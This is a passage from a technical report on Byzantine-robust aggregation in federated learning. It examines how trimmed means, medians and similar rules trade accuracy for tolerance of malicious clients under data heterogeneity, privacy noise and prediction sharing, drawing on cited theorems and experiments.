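$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\kappa \sigma^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}.$$

The first error comes from differences among the honest clients' data, and the second comes from batch noise. If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant $\mu$, dividing both errors by $\mu$ gives a bound on how far the loss is from its minimum. When clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, only the first error remains.

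Ruan and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight by constructing an aggregation rule that makes the largest error $\kappa$ allows in every round. The errors add up to a steady drift, as if the server were training on a slightly different loss.

With one parameter, a few lines of algebra show where the formula comes from. Let $m$ be the average honest gradient. The honest variance is $G^2 + B^2m^2$, so a rule of coefficient $\kappa$ may return $m$ shifted by $\sqrt{\kappa(G^2 + B^2m^2)}$. If the shift always points the same way, training stops where it cancels $m$, which means that

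$$m^2 = \kappa(G^2 + B^2m^2), \quad\text{or}\quad m^2 = \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

At $\kappa = 0.1$ and $G^2 = 1$, the remaining squared gradient is 0.1 for $B^2 = 0$, 0.2 for $B^2 = 5$ and 1 for $B^2 = 9$. Once $B^2$ reaches 10, the shift is always larger than the gradient, and the model never stops drifting away.

Nobody would use such a rule in practice, but the proof shows that the bounds can't be improved using only a rule's $\kappa$. A particular rule may well do better. With the trimmed mean, differences in clients' data do produce the error, as in the earlier examples with zeros and ones. Errors from symmetric batch noise largely cancel over many rounds if nobody attacks, but attackers can prevent this. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showing that any method that ignores who sent which message has an error of at least order $(f/n)\,\sigma^2$.

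To separate the two sources of spread, they trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 clients, no attackers and four robust rules. When clients held very different mixes of digits and used batches of 64 images, all the rules did noticeably worse than a plain average, and momentum made almost no difference. When clients held similar data and used a single image per batch, the rules did much worse than the average, but adding momentum brought them about level with it. On CIFAR-10, with both sources present, momentum narrowed the gap but did not close it.

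### When the plain average does better

*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* found that the plain average can do better than robust rules against clients that only mislabel their data, if honest clients' data differ enough. The argument compares $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, with $A$, the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that average. A Byzantine client can make $A$ as large as it likes, but a client that only changes labels can't, at least in softmax regression, a simple classifier whose gradients have a maximum size that depends on the inputs. If each honest client holds a single class of images, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, so poisoned clients don't stand out from honest ones.

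For gradient descent, the error that remains after many rounds is at most

$$10\,\rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ with a robust rule, and } \ 10\,\alpha^2A^2 \ \text{ with the plain average.}$$

Here $\rho$ is similar to $\kappa$, but compares the aggregation error with the largest honest deviation instead of the variance. Every rule has a $\rho$ of at least $\min\{\alpha/(1-2\alpha), 1\}$. When $A = \xi$, the bound for a robust rule is therefore at least 1.6 times the bound for the average with one poisoned client in ten, and at least 6.3 times with three in ten.

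Upper bounds alone don't show which of the two is better. But as long as $A$ is not much larger than $\xi$, the average also comes within a constant factor of the best any algorithm can do without knowing which clients are poisoned.

The extended version of *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* tests this on MNIST with ten clients, one of which replaces each digit $y$ with $9-y$. A single number, the Dirichlet parameter, sets how evenly the digits are spread over the clients, and lower values mean more different data. The trimmed mean removes one value from each end. Test accuracies were:

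| Dirichlet parameter | Average, no labels changed | Trimmed mean, no labels changed | Average, all labels changed | Trimmed mean, all labels changed | Best other defence, all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 91.3% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 93.8% |
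| 0.03 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 75.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 80.1% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% |

The two columns without changed labels are the most useful here because no client is attacking. The tolerance is the same in every row, but its cost rises from 0.1 to 14.5 points as the clients' data become more different, while the plain average barely changes.

Under attack, the average beats the trimmed mean in every row. It is still a poor choice in the third, fourth and fifth rows, where another defence beats it by 8 to 11 points. At a parameter of 0.1, for example, LFighter does best. It sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one. The average beats every defence only in the last row, so data must be very different to count as "sufficiently different". The average won more often when the attacker changed only some of the labels.

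*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the argument to networks without a server, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours. When clients have very different data, a weighted average can be the more robust choice if the attackers' share of the whole network is smaller than their share of some client's neighbourhood, or if the honest clients do not form one connected network. It can also be more robust if the honest network is sparse and attackers are common among a client's neighbours.

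### Attacks that break the average

The case for the average collapses if attackers can send whatever they like, since $A$ then has no limit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, ran several such attacks on a text classifier trained on AGNews, a set of news articles. Each round had ten honest clients and, under attack, four Byzantine ones. The clients multiplied their updates by their own loss, to give more weight to clients that the model serves badly. Accuracies, averaged over the runs that finished, were:

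| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Reversed updates | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.5% | 27.1% | 64.0% | 40.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.6% | 79.7% | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| Krum | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 77.4% |

Sending random noise takes no skill or knowledge, and it made the average perform 54 points worse. An operator who relies on the average therefore has to be sure that every client runs the training code.

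The trimmed mean handled the noise well, but it did worse than plain averaging against reversed updates and no better against Min-Max. In a Min-Max attack, the Byzantine clients move their message as far from the honest average as they can while keeping its distance from every honest message within the largest distance between any two honest messages. The more the honest clients differ, the further the attackers can move their message.

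Other attacks also hide within the spread of honest updates. In one called "a little is enough", attackers send the average honest update, shifted in every coordinate by a fixed number of the honest updates' standard deviations. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* revisits this attack and another designed for clients with similar data. It finds that both become much more effective when calibrated to the wider spread that occurs when clients' data differ, and that they often do more damage than Min-Max. Differences among honest clients therefore increase a robust rule's prediction error in two ways, because the rule discards more useful information and the attackers who get past it do more harm.

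### Noise added for privacy

A client's messages can reveal a lot about its data. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that any output of the system be almost as likely if one record, or one whole client, were different. A number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the probabilities may change, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The usual method is to shorten any message longer than $C$ to length $C$ and then add random noise to every message.

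If clients do not trust whoever receives their messages, they have to add the privacy noise themselves. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) analyse networks without a server and find that this noise increases the error caused by defending against attackers.

A plain average of $n$ honest clients reduces privacy noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to $\tau/\sqrt n$, but the noise also widens the range of updates that attackers can send without standing out. In the earlier case of 100 clients with 10 attackers, the attackers could cause a shift about twice the noise in a plain average. The same ratio applies if privacy noise accounts for most of the spread among honest clients. The noise is drawn anew each round, whereas attackers can push in the same direction every time.

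A trusted server can avoid this by adding the noise after aggregation, which leaves the honest messages unchanged. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement and requires privacy for a client's entire dataset.

The server adds noise to hide any one client's effect on the result, and a higher tolerance requires more noise even if no client attacks. Changing one client's value moves a plain average by $1/n$ of the change, but it can move the trimmed mean by $1/(n-2\hat f)$ of the change, because the trimmed mean averages fewer values. The noise must therefore be up to $1/(1-2\beta)$ times as large, which is 1.25 times at 10% trimming and twice at 25%.

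Xiang and colleagues also prove a limit for any algorithm. Leaving out constants, the expected squared gradient is at least

$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \Big(1 + \frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability with which the privacy guarantee may fail. The first term is the price of attackers and the second is the price of privacy, which attackers make somewhat higher. Both contain $G^2$, so different data make both more expensive.

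The number of data points per client does not appear in the bound because, in the worst case, all of a client's points are identical, and more copies don't make the client easier to hide. The privacy term falls as $1/n^2$ as clients are added, if the fraction of attackers stays the same. Each extra round reveals a little more, so with the other settings fixed, the variance of the server's noise has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

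The guarantees depend heavily on whether the server is trusted. Xiang and colleagues compare their method with CAFCOR, in which clients add the noise and coordinate it so that much of it cancels. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, the bound for CAFCOR in a large model contains an extra term of about $f$ times what the privacy error would be without attackers. For their own method, the extra term is only $f/n$ times that error. With 250 attackers among 1,000 clients, the factors are 250 and 0.25.

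In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with those numbers of clients, their method was also more accurate with the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median did not reach useful accuracy under privacy, because one client can have a large effect on either, so the server has to add a lot of noise.

### Which honest clients lose most

Robust rules compare each client's messages with the others' but have no information about the quality of its data. The smallest clients might lose most, because having little data makes their messages noisy. Malkani (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, using real medical data split by hospital or region, with four to six clients in each set.

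On heart disease data from four hospitals, the robust rules gave the least influence to the smallest one, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the training records. On breast cancer data from six regions and skin images from six centres, they discounted larger institutions instead. On those two datasets, the correlation between an institution's size and its influence was between −0.35 and −0.77 for the medians, the trimmed mean and a rule that shortens distant updates. On all three datasets, the discounted institutions were the ones with the most unusual updates.

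Giving less weight to a large honest client can reduce accuracy substantially. Malkani compared training with and without each hospital's data, to separate the loss of a hospital's honest data from the damage it does as an attacker. When the largest skin centre turned malicious, under rules that count every client equally, the loss of its data accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 points of the drop in accuracy and the attack for 2.3 to 3.8. On the heart data, the drop from losing the largest hospital's records was 15 to 19 points. These data-loss figures are for complete exclusion, so a rule that only gives an honest hospital less weight should reduce accuracy less.

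Weighting clients by how much data they have is the obvious remedy, but it can give one client control of the result. The largest skin centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median always returns that centre's value. When Malkani made that centre the attacker, weighted rules lost 16 to 25 points more than they would have from losing its data alone.

Clients that the current model serves badly are also at risk of being mistaken for attackers, because a high loss often comes with a large gradient. The problem is worse in systems that deliberately amplify such clients, like the one Sun and colleagues study. An update that is twice as long may come from an honest client whose loss is twice as high or from an attacker who scaled it up, and the server can't tell which from length alone. Sun and colleagues' method, FUSE, also checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture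 of classes, using 20 labelled examples per class held by the server. It still rejected up to 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high losses.

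## What does the trade-off look like when clients share predictions instead of gradients?

Each client can fit its own model and send the server its prediction for a given input. The server then combines the clients' predictions into one, so an aggregation error directly changes the final prediction. When clients send gradients instead, an aggregation error affects predictions only through many rounds of training.

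*Byzantine-resilient federated online learning for Gaussian process regression* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes a trade-off between prediction error and the number of Byzantine clients its method can tolerate. The method trims the clients' predictions, each of which is a number with a stated uncertainty. The paper's experiments support the trade-off, but its theorem does not prove it.

### How one client predicts

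Gaussian process regression uses known examples to predict a number, such as the torque on a robot's joint given the arm's position and speed. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. The kernel, a function $k(d)$, sets how closely related the outputs should be for two inputs a distance $d$ apart. It equals the prior variance $v_0$ at $d = 0$ and falls towards zero as $d$ grows.

Each prediction consists of a mean, which is the best guess, and a variance, which is the stated uncertainty. The full method uses all the data points at once, and Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, put its practical limit at about 10,000 points. The clients of Zhang and colleagues use only the data point nearest to the input, so they can easily add new data as it arrives. If that point is a distance $d$ away and has the measured value $y$, with noise of variance $v_e$, the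 client reports

$$m = \frac{k(d)}{v_0 + v_e}\,y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = v_0 - \frac{k(d)^2}{v_0 + v_e}.$$

For example, let $v_0 = 1$ and $v_e = 0.01$. A client with a data point exactly at the input reports $0.99y$ with a variance of about 0.01. A client with no data nearby reports roughly 0 with a variance of 1, as it would have before seeing any data.

### Two cuts instead of one

The server receives a mean $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$ from each client. For each input it then does the following:

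1. It sorts the means and marks the clients with the $\hat f$ highest and the $\hat f$ lowest.
2. It sorts the variances and marks clients in the same way.
3. It keeps the set $I$ of clients that it did not mark in either step.
4. It averages their means, giving more weight to clients that are more certain:

$$\hat m = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} m_i / v_i}{\sum_{i \in I} 1/v_i}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{|I|}{\sum_{i \in I} 1/v_i}.$$

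The cut on variances protects against clients that overstate their certainty. Suppose nine honest clients state a variance of 1 and an attacker states 0.001. Without this cut, an attacker whose mean survives the first cut would carry over 99% of the weight and could move the result almost anywhere within the honest range.

This protection lowers the number of attackers the server can tolerate. Each cut removes a fraction $2\beta$ of the clients. If both cuts remove the same clients, a fraction $1-2\beta$ remains, but if they remove different ones, only $1-4\beta$ remains. With eight clients, the server keeps between four and six when $\hat f = 1$, but may keep none when $\hat f = 2$.

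The method therefore requires $\beta$ to be below one quarter, while trimming a single value per client works up to one half. With 40 clients, it can tolerate at most nine malicious clients instead of 19. At nine, the server could be left with only four clients. If the order of the means is unrelated to the order of the variances, the server keeps about $(1-2\beta)^2$ of the clients on average, or 12 out of 40.

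*Byzantine-tolerant federated Gaussian process regression for streaming data* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhu, 2022), an earlier version of the work, attributes the limit to clients sending two quantities, a mean and a variance, instead of one. The server could avoid the limit and still use both quantities if it removed clients only for extreme means and replaced any variance beyond the cut-off with the cut-off value. Every mean and variance it used would then still lie within the honest range, for any $\beta$ from $\alpha$ up to one half.

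### Removing the clients that know most

Clients with data closest to the input usually report the lowest variances, so the cut on variances removes the best-informed clients, along with any attackers who pretend to be well informed.

Suppose the true value is 4 and all ten clients are honest. Two have data at the input and report 4 with a variance of 0.01. The other eight have no data nearby and report 0 with a variance of 1. Without trimming, the two informed clients carry 96% of the weight and the server predicts 3.85. With $\hat f = 2$, the server removes both informed clients and predicts 0, so the error rises from 0.15 to 4.

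Any other rule that tolerates two attackers would also have to return 0, since the other eight clients agree exactly.

The last step of the method limits the damage. Each client compares the server's variance with its own and, in the simplest version, keeps its own prediction if its own variance is lower. The two informed clients in the example therefore still predict 4, but the other eight do not get the help they needed from the server.

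### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any input, the server's error is with high probability at most

$$\Theta + R \cdot \frac{2\alpha}{1-4\beta} \cdot \Theta.$$

The first part, $\Theta$, is the bound without attackers or trimming. It covers measurement noise, the distance to the nearest data point, and the pull towards 0 when data are sparse or noisy. $R$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance that honest clients can report under the assumptions. With $v_0 = 1$ and $v_e = 0.01$ for every client, $R$ is close to 1 if all clients have data everywhere, and it approaches 101 if some have large gaps in their data.

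The theorem also bounds the server's stated variance:

$$(1-2\beta)\,v_{\min} \;\le\; \hat v \;\le\; \frac{v_{\max}}{1-4\beta},$$

where $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the limits on the honest clients' variances. The factors in the two bounds come out as follows:

| Attackers $\alpha$ | Trimmed at each end, $\beta$ | Error factor $\frac{2\alpha}{1-4\beta}$ | Lowest stated variance, relative to $v_{\min}$ | Highest stated variance, relative to $v_{\max}$ |
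|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.125 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 15% | 22.5% | 3 | 0.55 | 10 |

When $\alpha$ is fixed, the second part of the error bound grows as $1/(1-4\beta)$, not in proportion to $\beta$ as Zhang and colleagues say. With 15% attackers, raising $\beta$ from 15% to 22.5% makes this part four times as large. Raising $\beta$ from 5% to 10% increases it by a third, while raising $\beta$ from 20% to 22.5% doubles it.

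If $\alpha = 0$, the second part is zero at every $\beta$. Under the formula, tolerating more malicious clients therefore adds no error when nobody attacks, although it adds a lot in the example with ten clients.

### Why the theorem does not prove the trade-off

Two lemmas in the same paper lead to a simpler and stronger bound. Lemma 5 covers the means that survive trimming. Each of them lies between two honest means, and every honest mean is within $\Theta$ of the true value, so every surviving mean is too. The server's prediction is a weighted average of these surviving means, so its error is also at most $\Theta$, whatever the weights are. The proof of Lemma 9 uses this step to get a bound that contains neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$.

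The second part of the theorem's bound is thus unnecessary. It appears because the proof allows a difference of up to $2\Theta$ between the mean each surviving attacker sent and the one it would have sent if honest, then adds the weighted total of these differences to $\Theta$. But $\Theta$ was already large enough to cover the surviving attackers.

The lemmas have a gap. The bound on an honest client's error holds with probability $1-\delta$ for each client separately, but the argument is valid only if the bound holds for all honest clients at once. Replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2n/\delta)$ in the noise term of $\Theta$ fixes this. The change makes the noise term 41% larger with 40 clients and $\delta = 5\%$, but the bound still does not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

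Trimming may still increase the prediction error, but $\Theta$ is a very loose bound. Even the worst-informed honest client can guarantee it alone, so it leaves out the benefit of averaging and can't show how much of that benefit trimming removes. With $v_0 = 1$, $v_e = 0.01$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the original noise term is 0.27 whether there are four clients or 4,000. If 40 clients all had data at the input, averaging their predictions would reduce the typical noise to 0.016.

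### What the stated uncertainty leaves out

The variance bounds widen in both directions as $\beta$ rises, so they allow the server's prediction to become either more or less uncertain. But Zhang and colleagues interpret them to mean that the prediction becomes more uncertain, because the server discards more information.

The bounds on the server's variance are also wider than necessary. The server's variance is the harmonic mean of the surviving variances, each of which lies within the range of the honest clients' variances, so it must lie between $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ at any permitted $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues had already proved this in 2022. The later version's bounds are wider because its proof is looser.

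How the server combines certainties matters more. Deisenroth and Ng compare several methods, each a form of "product of experts". In the standard product, the certainties $1/v_i$ add up, so 40 clients with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 1/40. This leads to overconfidence, especially where there are no data. Giving each client a weight of $1/n$ leaves the predicted mean unchanged but averages the certainties, which tends to overstate the uncertainty where data are plentiful.

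The server also averages the clients' certainties. If it removes 36 of 40 equally certain clients, its stated variance stays the same, although the independent noise in its prediction may have ten times the variance. A user who relies on the stated variance may therefore not realize that a high tolerance has made the predictions noisier. The stated variance changes only when the removed clients were more or less certain than the rest, as in the example with ten clients, where it rises from 0.05 to 1.

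### Experiments with numerical predictions

The main tests use a wavy function of one input, with values between about −5 and 4 and measurement noise of variance 0.01. Forty clients share the training data. In one test, Zhang and colleagues varied the function 50 times and made six clients (15%) Byzantine, with $\beta = \alpha$ and 10,000 training points. The mean squared errors were:

| Setting | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
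|---|---|---|
| No attack, no trimming | 0.0049 | 0.07 |
| Attack, with trimming | 0.0236 | 0.15 |
| Attack, no trimming | 26.5 | 5.2 |

Trimming prevents nearly all of the damage, but the typical error is still about twice as large as without an attack. These figures do not show how much of the increase comes from trimming itself, because there is no result for trimming without attackers.

The undefended error is also lower than expected. In the basic attack, Byzantine clients report a mean of 100 and leave their variances unchanged. If the six Byzantine clients did this here and were about as certain as the others, they would raise the average by about 15, giving a squared error of over 200. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

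In a second test, Zhang and colleagues varied the tolerance $\beta$ while keeping the attackers the same. For each fraction of attackers $\alpha$ from 2.5% to 15%, they started at $\beta = \alpha$ and raised $\beta$ to 22.5% in steps of 2.5 percentage points. The error grew as the server trimmed more, so the increase came from the higher tolerance. This is much better evidence for the trade-off than the theorem.

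However, the attack in this test was easy to stop. A mean of 100 is far outside the function's range, so trimming at $\beta = \alpha$ already removes every attacker. Trimming by variance discarded information from honest clients without adding protection, because there were no falsely confident predictions to remove. The result could differ for an attack that stays within the honest range, since extra trimming can sometimes reduce the bias it causes.

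With 15% attackers, the trimmed rule also had a lower error than the median at every training set size. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the median using less of the data. The median protects against 19 Byzantine clients out of 40, while the trimmed rule was set for six, so part of the gap is probably due to the median's higher tolerance. But the trimmed rule also weights clients by certainty, which may explain some of the gap.

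Two robot-arm datasets provide a more realistic test. SARCOS contains measurements from a real arm, and the task is to predict the torque at one joint from the positions, speeds and accelerations of seven joints (21 inputs). Kin40k comes from a simulator. As the size of the attack grew from 1 to 100, the error rose steeply without a defence but stayed low with trimming.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether clients still gain from taking part. With 100 clients, five of them Byzantine, and $\beta = 5\%$, the mean squared errors at the largest training sizes were:

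| Dataset | One client alone | Server | Client, choosing between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARCOS, 40,000 points | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Kin40k, 5,000 points | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The client did better with the server's help, even though the server discarded some honest predictions. Each test used only 40 points, so if the errors are roughly normal, each figure has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The small gaps between the last two columns are therefore weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out an untrimmed server without attackers, so it cannot show how much a tolerance of 5% adds to the prediction error.

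### When the predictions are probabilities

A predicted torque can be any number, so a single attacker can shift an untrimmed average of torques by any amount. A classifier predicts probabilities that add up to one, which limits what an attacker can send.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a system in which clients send class probabilities for a public set of unlabelled examples. The server averages these probabilities and trains its own model to match the average. Two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so even without trimming, attackers can change the server's gradient by at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$, where $C$ depends on the model and the data.

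In a test with 20 clients on CINIC-10, a set of small images, random labels from 45% of the clients lowered accuracy only from 80.2% to 76.9%. Ordinary federated averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise as their parameters. Random labels are a mild attack, and accuracy fell to 45.9% when the attackers instead gave all their probability to the class least similar to the one honest clients favoured. An operator who expects few attackers can therefore leave the average untrimmed and risk only a limited, though possibly large, loss.

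The server can also skip training its own model. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems in which the server collects class probabilities from every client's model for each query and chooses the class with the highest combined probability. Clients send no separate variance, so the server trims only once and can tolerate just under half the clients being malicious.

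Trimming matters here only if it changes which class comes out on top. For a query $x$, let the margin be the gap between the top two classes in the average of all the clients' true predictions. Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities for the class they disagree on most. With $\hat f = f$, Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean can choose a different class from the uncorrupted average only if the margin is below

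$$\frac{2\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{n-f}}\,\big(\sqrt{\kappa n} + \sqrt{f}\,\big).$$

The term $\sqrt{\kappa n}$ accounts for the aggregation error, and $\sqrt{f}$ accounts for the loss of the predictions that the attackers would have sent if they were honest. For four attackers among 17 clients, the coefficient $\kappa$ that Dhasade and colleagues use gives a threshold of $5.6\sigma_x$. With the trimmed mean's exact coefficient, $4/9$, the threshold is $2.6\sigma_x$.

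With the same tolerance and no attackers, the threshold is $2\sqrt{4/13}\,\sigma_x$, or about $1.1\sigma_x$. If $\sigma_x$ is 0.1, a tolerance of four can change the chosen class only when the top two classes are within 0.11 of each other. Tolerance therefore adds no error on queries with a larger gap, and on the rest it may change the answer, though not always for the worse.

Dhasade and colleagues tested several rules on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. The accuracies under three of the attacks were:

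| Rule | Reversed scores | All probability on the least likely class | Attack optimized against the server's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 78.8% | 66.6% | 39.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 74.8% | 74.9% | 44.9% |
| Median | 65.8% | 66.1% | 41.7% |

Attackers who reverse their scores do so little harm that the plain average does best, with the trimmed mean 4 points behind it and the median 13. When attackers instead put all their probability on the least likely class, the trimmed mean beats the average by 8.3 points, while the median does no better than the average. Under the optimized attack, all three rules fail on most images, and the trimmed mean recovers less than 6 points.

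## How much accuracy do trained models lose on new data?

Chen and colleagues ran the most extensive test of how tolerance affects accuracy on new data when clients train one model together. Their experiments cover eight levels of tolerance, three degrees of difference among the clients' data, and either no attackers or four. A few of the results appeared earlier in this report, to separate the effect of tolerance from the effect of attackers.

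### Sixteen clients, eight tolerances

Each of 16 clients held 3,125 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Chen and colleagues drew every client's mix of the ten classes at random, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 (very different data), 1 or 10 (similar data). The clients trained a ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, and the server combined their updates with the trimmed mean. Clients with very different data trained for 800 rounds of one pass through their data, and the others for 400 rounds of two passes. The Byzantine clients' random noise came from a normal distribution centred on zero. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

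| Tolerance $\hat f$ | No attackers, very different | No attackers, moderate | No attackers, similar | Four attackers, very different | Four attackers, moderate | Four attackers, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
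| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

Without attackers, raising the number of malicious clients tolerated from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by 22.2 points when clients had very different data and by 2.4 points when they had similar data. The model got about 65% more test pictures wrong in the first case and about 12% more in the second.

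With similar data, nearly all of that loss had occurred by $\hat f = 4$. Between $\hat f = 4$ and $\hat f = 7$, where the server averages only the middle two of 16 values, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling noise on 10,000 test images.

When clients' data differed greatly, the largest single drop in accuracy, 9.3 points, came when the tolerance $\hat f$ rose from 1 to 2. One likely reason is that, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, most clients' data comes mainly from a few classes. If each of the 16 clients had data mainly from one class, there would be 1.6 clients per class on average, so a tolerance of two would often be enough to trim all the clients that had mainly trained on a given class.

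### What four random attackers did

With four attackers, accuracy rose sharply when $\hat f$ increased from 3 to 4. It rose from 11.5% to 54.6% with very different data and from 25.7% to 75.8% with similar data, compared with 10% for guessing.

The severe failure at a tolerance of three ($\hat f = 3$) is a little surprising, because random noise is poorly coordinated. In each coordinate, an attacker's value is about equally likely to fall above or below the honest values. With a tolerance of three, an attacker's value gets through only if all four attackers' values fall on the same side, which happens with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one in eight. So in a typical round the noise reached only an eighth of the network's parameters, and that was enough to ruin the model. At $\hat f = 2$ it reaches five eighths of them, and at lower tolerances all of them.

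At $\hat f = 4$ and above, the server removes every attacker, and the same reasoning gives the number of honest values it removes along with them. On average two attackers lie at each end, so a tolerance of four trims two of the twelve honest values from each end, or 17%. Without attackers it would trim four of sixteen, or 25%. Matching the two conditions by the share of honest values trimmed, for very different data, gives:

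| Tolerance with four attackers | Honest values trimmed at each end | Accuracy with four attackers | Accuracy without attackers at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| 6 | 33% | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| 7 | 42% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Three figures in the last column are interpolated between neighbouring tolerances. The two accuracies never differ by more than 2.3 points, so the share of honest values that the server trims explains most of the pattern, including the odd result that accuracy at $\hat f = 4$ was higher with attackers than without.

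The match is less close in the moderate and similar columns, where accuracy is 2 to 4 points lower with attackers than without them at the same share. In the runs with attackers, the server has lost a quarter of its training data, and it trims honest values unevenly whenever the attackers are unevenly distributed.

The comparison also shows that these attackers did little once the server trimmed enough, but Chen and colleagues did not try an attacker who stays inside the honest range. They tested one aggregation rule on one network and one dataset, and reported one accuracy per setting with no spread over repeated runs. With 16 clients, tolerating even one malicious client means trimming 6% from each end, while a system with thousands of clients could trim 1%.

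### Two other experiments

Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of tolerance with no attackers, again with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a Dirichlet parameter as low as 0.1. Tolerance again reduced accuracy, and the losses were larger. When the clients' data differed greatly, plain averaging reached about 89% accuracy. With tolerance set to seven malicious clients, MultiKrum fell to about 40% and the trimmed mean to about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

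Before any trimming, accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the two sets of experiments, so their training procedures must have differed considerably, and the sizes of their losses are not comparable. But both show that a high tolerance for malicious clients can greatly reduce accuracy when no client attacks.

MultiKrum was more accurate than the trimmed mean, even though the trimmed mean has the best possible coefficient in worst-case theory. This may be partly because MultiKrum, in its common form, averages $n - \hat f$ whole messages, while the trimmed mean keeps only $n - 2\hat f$ values in each coordinate. Nearest-neighbour mixing set for a single attacker brought the trimmed mean's accuracy back up to about 86%, though this setting also gives weaker protection.

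The third experiment, in Nayak's (2024) *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated a task resembling fraud detection, with 12,000 artificial records, about 30% of them in the class to be detected. Twenty clients held different mixes of the two classes. The server kept its tolerance fixed, trimming the highest 30% and lowest 30% of values to leave eight of 20, while the share of Byzantine clients rose from 0 to 35%. Each attacker reversed and doubled its update.

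With fewer than about 20% attackers, the plain average and the trimmed mean both stayed near 84.1%, the accuracy of an average with no attack. Discarding 60% of the values therefore did little harm on this task. This contrasts with the CIFAR-10 results, but with only two classes, a server is much less likely to trim the updates of all the clients with data from one class.

When attackers made up more than 20% of clients, accuracy with the plain average fell steeply, reaching 32% when their share was 35%. Summing the updates explains much of this drop. If all clients computed the same update $g$ and each attacker sent $-2g$ instead, 13 honest clients and seven attackers would sum to $13g - 14g = -g$, which would move the model in the wrong direction. Accuracy with the trimmed mean declined more gently until the attackers' share neared the trimmed fraction. Beyond that point it need not drop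 as suddenly as in the CIFAR-10 test, because an attacker's update that survives trimming here is only twice as large as an honest one.

Accuracy understates the damage on a task like this. Always choosing the commoner class would score about 70%. Nayak therefore also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector. At 25% attackers, within the trimmed mean's tolerance, the results were:

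| Rule | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.72 |
| Average, attacked | 67.7% | 0.03 |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 76.7% | 0.39 |

Accuracy fell by 7.4 points while the F1 score fell by nearly half, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the harm.

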